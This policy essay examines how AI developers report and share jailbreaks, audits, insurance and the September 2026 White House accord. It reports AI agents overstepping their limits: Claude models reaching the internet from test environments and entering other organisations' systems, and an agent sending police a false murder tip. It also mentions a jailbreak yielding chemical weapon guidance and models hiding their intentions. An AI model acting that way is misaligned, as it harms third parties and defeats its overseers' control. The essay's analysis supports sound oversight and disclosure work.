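Safety information can also be dangerous in itself. Hardly anyone can use an airline's report of a badly lit runway to cause a crash, but a working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to the developer trying to block it. So are the details of how a model helped design a weapon. This is a good argument for a private channel with few members, but it conflicts with the case for including every developer whose model has the same flaw.

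### Reporting a jailbreak

People outside the companies find many of the flaws. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), the specialists Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how difficult it is to report them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automatic reply.

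They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws related to biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's NDA bars them from discussing flaws without the company's consent, even after the flaws have been fixed.

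Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting other security flaws. Google says that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix and directs people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method of attack. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

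The NDAs may also stop a warning from reaching other companies. A researcher might find a jailbreak that works on models from three developers and report it to one of them under an NDA. It is unclear whether the researcher may then tell the other two, which could remain exposed unless the first developer warns them.

Companies have reasons to avoid hearing about flaws. A record showing that a developer knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. The commercial cost of a reported flaw can also be high. In June 2026, the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak involving hacking.

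That episode also led to a better channel for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic now lets anyone report a hacking jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious such jailbreaks are. Its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks is still closed, which suggests that outside pressure drove the change more than the severity of the danger did.

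Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer at once and allow publication after a fixed time. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT's system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in the proposal, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers. Still, CERT's long record suggests that companies can accept such an arrangement. It would work less well for AI if jailbreaks take much longer to fix than ordinary software bugs, as Google believes they do.

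### The dismissals at OpenAI

Sharing also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to outsiders. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

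The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a different account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say they don't believe they ever went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. They argue that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies at the time.

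Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says senior people at OpenAI knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about new model designs to the press.

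The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have information it can't publish without exposing more secrets or its former employees' private affairs. If the researchers did mishandle secrets, the company had a legitimate reason to act, because rivals won't share information with a company that can't protect it. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI punished someone for how he did a job it had given him.

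Under either account, other employees have reason to be more careful. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and the researchers also feared that the company would use the dismissals to retreat from that promise. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says it hasn't abandoned its commitment.

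Aviation's reporting programmes deal with this problem by stating in advance which mistakes they forgive. An AI developer could similarly write rules on what staff may tell an evaluator or a rival, and whom to ask when the rules don't cover a case. Some employees would still say too little, but fewer would have to guess what they may share.

### Has sharing made models safer?

Nobody has measured well what sharing has achieved. It has produced joint tests, guidance and a common severity scale, and a shared collection of jailbreaks has very likely helped a company block at least one. But the benefits haven't reached every model. In FAR.AI's tests, published more than a year after the Forum's agreement, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was far cheaper to break than the OpenAI and Anthropic models, although all three companies belong to the Forum.

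They could have been even further apart without it. A company may also know about an attack but decide that blocking it would inconvenience too many legitimate users. Still, those results are hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing soon brings every member up to the standard of the best.

The Forum could measure whether sharing jailbreaks helps other members fix them. When a member reports a new set, testers could try them on the other members' models that day and again a month later. If 60 out of 100 worked on a rival's model at first and only 10 did after a month, the warning probably helped. The testers would also need to try unshared jailbreaks, in case the model had become harder to break in general.

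Without such figures, a company can get credit for cooperating while the public learns nothing about how it responds to warnings. A member could receive the same jailbreaks as the other members, leave its model vulnerable to them and still describe itself as part of the industry's safety effort. NDAs and confidential incident reports can hide the same failure. There is no evidence so far that a developer has used the Forum this way, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it. Outsiders know how cheaply someone could break Gemini 3.1 Pro because FAR.AI tested it and published the result.

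A company can make its safety record public while keeping the details of attacks secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks it receives for each model, how serious they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. The number of reports could mislead, because popular models attract more testers and a company that welcomes reports will receive more. Comparing how long developers take to fix serious flaws would be fairer, and publishing those times after the fix would help attackers very little.

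## Can ratings, sharing and minimum standards be combined?

In principle, developers could share dangerous details in private, publish how well each company does on safety and meet a common minimum standard, all at once. Several proposals combine two of these, but nobody has tried all three on frontier AI. The closest example is an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. They agreed to hire outside auditors, whose reports will go to the companies' own boards.

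### An aviation-style safety team for AI

Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, thinks AI companies work on safety as early airlines did, separately and mostly after something has gone wrong. He proposes a body modelled on CAST, in which companies, regulators and academics would look for hazards together. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe answers to both the company and the shared body. The body would also collect and analyse data from the AI systems, as airlines' analysts do with flight recordings.

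The button would probably catch everyday errors, such as several chatbots giving the same bad advice about a medicine. It would catch little misuse, because someone who got help with a cyberattack won't report it. It would also miss anything a model does inside the company that built it.

The bigger difficulty is that AI lacks much of the government oversight that surrounds aviation's pool. The FAA certifies aircraft, and its inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks the pool identified. American AI developers have no such inspector. The government can act against a model, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June, but it reviews new models under a voluntary framework that it doesn't intend to publish, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). An AI safety team could recommend a fix, but nobody would be responsible for asking developers why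 they hadn't adopted it.

Airlines' operations are also easier to compare than AI agents' work. Two airliners landing on the same runway do nearly the same thing, and analysts know roughly how fast each should be going. Two AI agents may have different tools, instructions and customers, so a higher rate of unsafe actions could reflect harder work, just as a hospital's higher death rate could reflect sicker patients. Data on AI agents would also include people's conversations and files, which are far more private than an aircraft's speed.

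The causes of AI failures are also less well understood than the causes of plane crashes. Crash investigators can usually reconstruct what went wrong, but AISI's researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's later models was real. And while a better terrain alarm helps every aircraft that carries one, a change in training that helps one company's model may not help another's.

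A shared body could start with failures that look alike across companies. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. At least part of the cause in these cases is an ordinary engineering mistake, and one company's fix would probably work for the others.

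### Floors with competition above them

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes compulsory minimum standards, with rewards for companies that exceed them. Companies and civil-society groups would write the standards under government supervision and update them as the technology changed. Continuing oversight, with penalties, would enforce compliance. Two American bodies already work roughly like this. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority applies an industry-written code under the supervision of the securities regulator, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation develops policies to prevent blackouts under the supervision of the federal energy regulator.

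Brookings sees two faults in a purely voluntary code. The least careful company can undo everyone else's work, and nobody can enforce the code. A supervised standard would address both. The proposal is vaguest about the reward. Brookings wants the market to favour companies that exceed the minimum, but doesn't explain why buyers would pay for the extra safety.

For many AI risks, customers might not reward safer developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing harm. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned. Since customers have little reason to pay for protecting strangers, governments might have to reward safer developers by buying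 from them.

A supervised process also needs a way to decide where to set the minimum. FAR.AI offers a practical one in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published alongside its leaderboard in July 2026. The standard lists kinds of attack that a frontier model should withstand, including only those that at least one developer's deployed defences already stop.

Suppose one developer builds a defence against a known class of jailbreak and runs it in a product that customers still like using. Its rivals can no longer plausibly argue that the defence is impossible or would ruin the product. FAR.AI can then add that class of attack to the list. The rivals must then stop the same attacks, though they can use their own methods, so one company's voluntary practice becomes the minimum for all. Volvo's seat belt also went from voluntary practice to requirement, but that took decades. Government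 purchasing rules could speed up the process for AI.

FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that passing its tests doesn't certify a model as secure. Failing is more informative, because it means attackers can break the model with techniques that comparable models already block.

This method can't produce a standard for a problem that no developer has solved. If nobody knows how to stop a model from hiding its intentions, there is no defence to copy, yet loss of control may be the risk for which a minimum standard matters most. The standard also rises only after some company has improved voluntarily. Developers of open-weight models may be unable to meet it, since anyone who downloads a model can remove the filters around it. That would be fair for a model that could help make a biological weapon, but harsh for one that couldn't.

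### Auditors and levels of assurance

FAR.AI can test safeguards from outside, but it can't see how a company uses its models internally or whether it follows its own policies. An auditor with access to confidential records could check both. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal".

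*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits that would check a company's safety claims against evidence such as the inner workings of its models, its records of decisions, how it divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. The audits would cover the whole company, including its information security and unreleased models.

Some audits would go deeper than others, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels:

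| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Matches the best current practice, and relies heavily on information from the company | Recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word, and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
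| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A level describes how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. A thorough audit could establish that a company's safeguards are poor. A public rating would therefore need to give both the finding and the level, so that readers could tell a good grade based on the company's own documents from one that an auditor has checked.

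The public would see a summary or redacted report, while the company's executives, its board and in some cases regulators would see the full version. Outsiders could then compare companies without learning their secrets. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because a new model or software update can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

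The plan depends on companies agreeing to all this. According to The Decoder, Brundage hopes business customers and insurers will demand audits if the government doesn't mandate them.

### Insurance

An insurer can turn the risk of a rare accident into a yearly premium. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion. If a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, the insurer has to charge at least $10 million a year. If a careless developer has a 3% chance, the insurer has to charge at least $30 million. The careless developer could save $20 million a year by reducing its risk to 1%, and the insurer has a reason to pay for an audit to tell the two apart.

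This works only if developers expect to pay for the harm they cause. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, describes growing support for making them pay even when they weren't negligent, as a tiger's owner must in many places if it injures someone. Kahn warns that the rule might not work and could hold back open-source AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one developer's blueprint for regulation and finds that liability for severe harm would give the blueprint's other duties force, but that the blueprint states it only as a principle.

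Insurance is weakest against catastrophes. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the policy in the example would cover only the first $1 billion, so the premium would give the developer no reason to prevent the other $99 billion. Insurers also have few past claims to estimate the risk from, and some have asked whether they may exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly, and to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

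Developers could instead jointly own an insurer. Each would then lose money when another had an accident, as American nuclear operators would, and would have good reason to insist on inspections. The owners would also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does. But there are few developers to share the losses. If five of them each paid in $20 million a year, they would need ten years to collect $1 billion, and the insurer might be unable to pay a large claim before then. They are also fierce competitors, so each would worry about what the inspectors might learn. Together, they could also set terms that kept new companies out.

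### What six companies agreed at the White House

The White House accord is the first step that most of the leading American developers have taken together towards outside audits. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. Under its four layers of control, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

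The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then promised:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
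| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene the independent directors who will check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The auditors have no deadline. Each company can set its own "minimum internal standards," so these don't create a shared minimum. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and good practice, which could lead to one.

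The internal team and the outside auditor both report to the board committee. None of the four layers sends its findings to the public, the government or rival companies. A director would learn that a safeguard had failed, but a customer comparing two models wouldn't, and neither would a competitor with the same fault. A company could publish a summary, and raters could reward it for doing so.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. The outside auditor is an improvement on the chemical industry's early programme. But an AI company that does badly under the accord answers only to its own board, whereas nuclear operators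 that did badly had to answer to their fellow chief executives and pay more for insurance.

There is also some sign of pooling. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Two of the signatories, Nvidia and SpaceX, weren't listed as members when the Forum's companies agreed to share safety information in 2025. If they haven't joined since, they will need some way to take part in these communications.

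### A worked case: one flaw in several models

Suppose testers at Company A find a way past its safeguards on biology. Rivals use similar defences, so they probably have the same flaw. Company A's records contain no sign that anyone outside the company has used the method.

The law probably wouldn't require A to report anything, since nothing has happened yet. In October 2026 the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose any known "rogue AI" incidents immediately, but the order covers things an agent has already done. According to Kahn, one of Anthropic's agents had filled in visa application forms and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic told the governments involved only months later. A, with no such incident to disclose, could fix its own model, say nothing and watch its rivals do worse in the next public test.

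A combined scheme could use an independent clearinghouse of the kind that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The deadlines here are only illustrative:

| When | Who learns of the flaw | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The clearinghouse | The full method, and how A plans to block it |
| Day 3 | Developers whose models have the flaw | The full method and any known defence |
| Day 3 | A government testing body, such as AISI | How serious the flaw is and which models have it |
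| Day 60 | The public | The type of flaw, its severity, the models affected and how long each took to fix |
| Next audit | A's auditor and board | Whether A reported everything it found |

The clearinghouse would test the method on other companies' models itself, so A wouldn't have to guess who was affected or discuss its designs with competitors. The public notice would never include the method. If a fix needed more than 60 days, the clearinghouse could delay publishing the details but still announce that a serious flaw existed. If A discovered that someone had used the flaw to cause harm, the ordinary laws on incidents and liability would apply, whatever A had reported.

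The public rating must not penalize A for reporting a flaw. Suppose A loses five points for a flaw whether it reports the flaw or an outsider exposes it, and a hidden flaw has a 30% chance of being exposed. A would lose five points by reporting the flaw but only 1.5 on average by hiding it, so it does better by hiding it. Now suppose A loses nothing for reporting a flaw if it fixes the flaw in time, but loses 15 points if it is caught hiding one. A would then lose 4.5 points on average by hiding the flaw, so it does better by reporting it.

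In general, a company that cares only about its score will report a flaw when

r < q × c

where r is the number of points it loses by reporting, q is the chance that a hidden flaw comes to light, and c is the number of points it loses if that happens. Auditors raise q. If access to A's internal test records doubled the chance of discovery from 30% to 60%, hiding would cost twice as much on average without any increase in the penalty.

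A bonus for every report would be a mistake, because a company could collect extra points by reporting one flaw as ten. It would be better to test all the affected models on day 60 and deduct points from any that still had the flaw, regardless of who reported it. A would have a small advantage because it started its repair first, and the public notice could credit it with the discovery. Once several developers had shown they could block the method, FAR.AI could add this requirement to the Minimal Standard, so that companies outside the scheme would have to block it too.

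A company might respond by looking less hard for flaws, since it can't conceal flaws it hasn't found. The auditor would therefore have to check how much testing the company does as well as the results. The clearinghouse would need very good security, because it would hold working attacks on most of the leading models, at least until developers fixed the flaws.

### Capture, ceilings and incumbents

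Auditors and raters may come to depend on the companies they judge. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so an auditor that lost one as a client would lose about a fifth of its possible market. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for lenient treatment. People who move between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

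These measures would help, but the company would still usually choose and pay its auditor. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few developers, the government might assess them faster and more independently itself, though its assessors could come under political pressure. The reformers also have ties to the industry. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Contributors to its paper include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already test frontier models and could gain work if audits became compulsory.

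Once a company has met the official minimum standard, it may see no reason to spend more on safety, particularly if compliance protects it in court. Brookings points to doctors, for whom failing to follow professional standards can be grounds for legal action. A law could treat AI developers the same way without making compliance a complete defence, so a company that met the standard but ignored an obvious danger could still be liable. Ratings that recognise safety beyond the minimum can also encourage companies to do more, as they did with cars, though protection improved more slowly for pedestrians than for the people inside.

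The third worry is that large companies will write rules that suit themselves. The administration worked out its review framework in private and presented it to a handful of firms. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry fear that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer for reviews because they know too little about them. Compliance costs can also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 10% at one that earns $50 million.

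Exempting every small company would be risky, since attackers will go to whichever capable model is easiest to break. A rule could instead apply only to models above a certain level of dangerous ability, whoever makes them, with public money to help small developers pay for the audit. Some of the tests would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't game them, but the thresholds and penalties could be published, which would let smaller companies and independent researchers object before the rules took effect.
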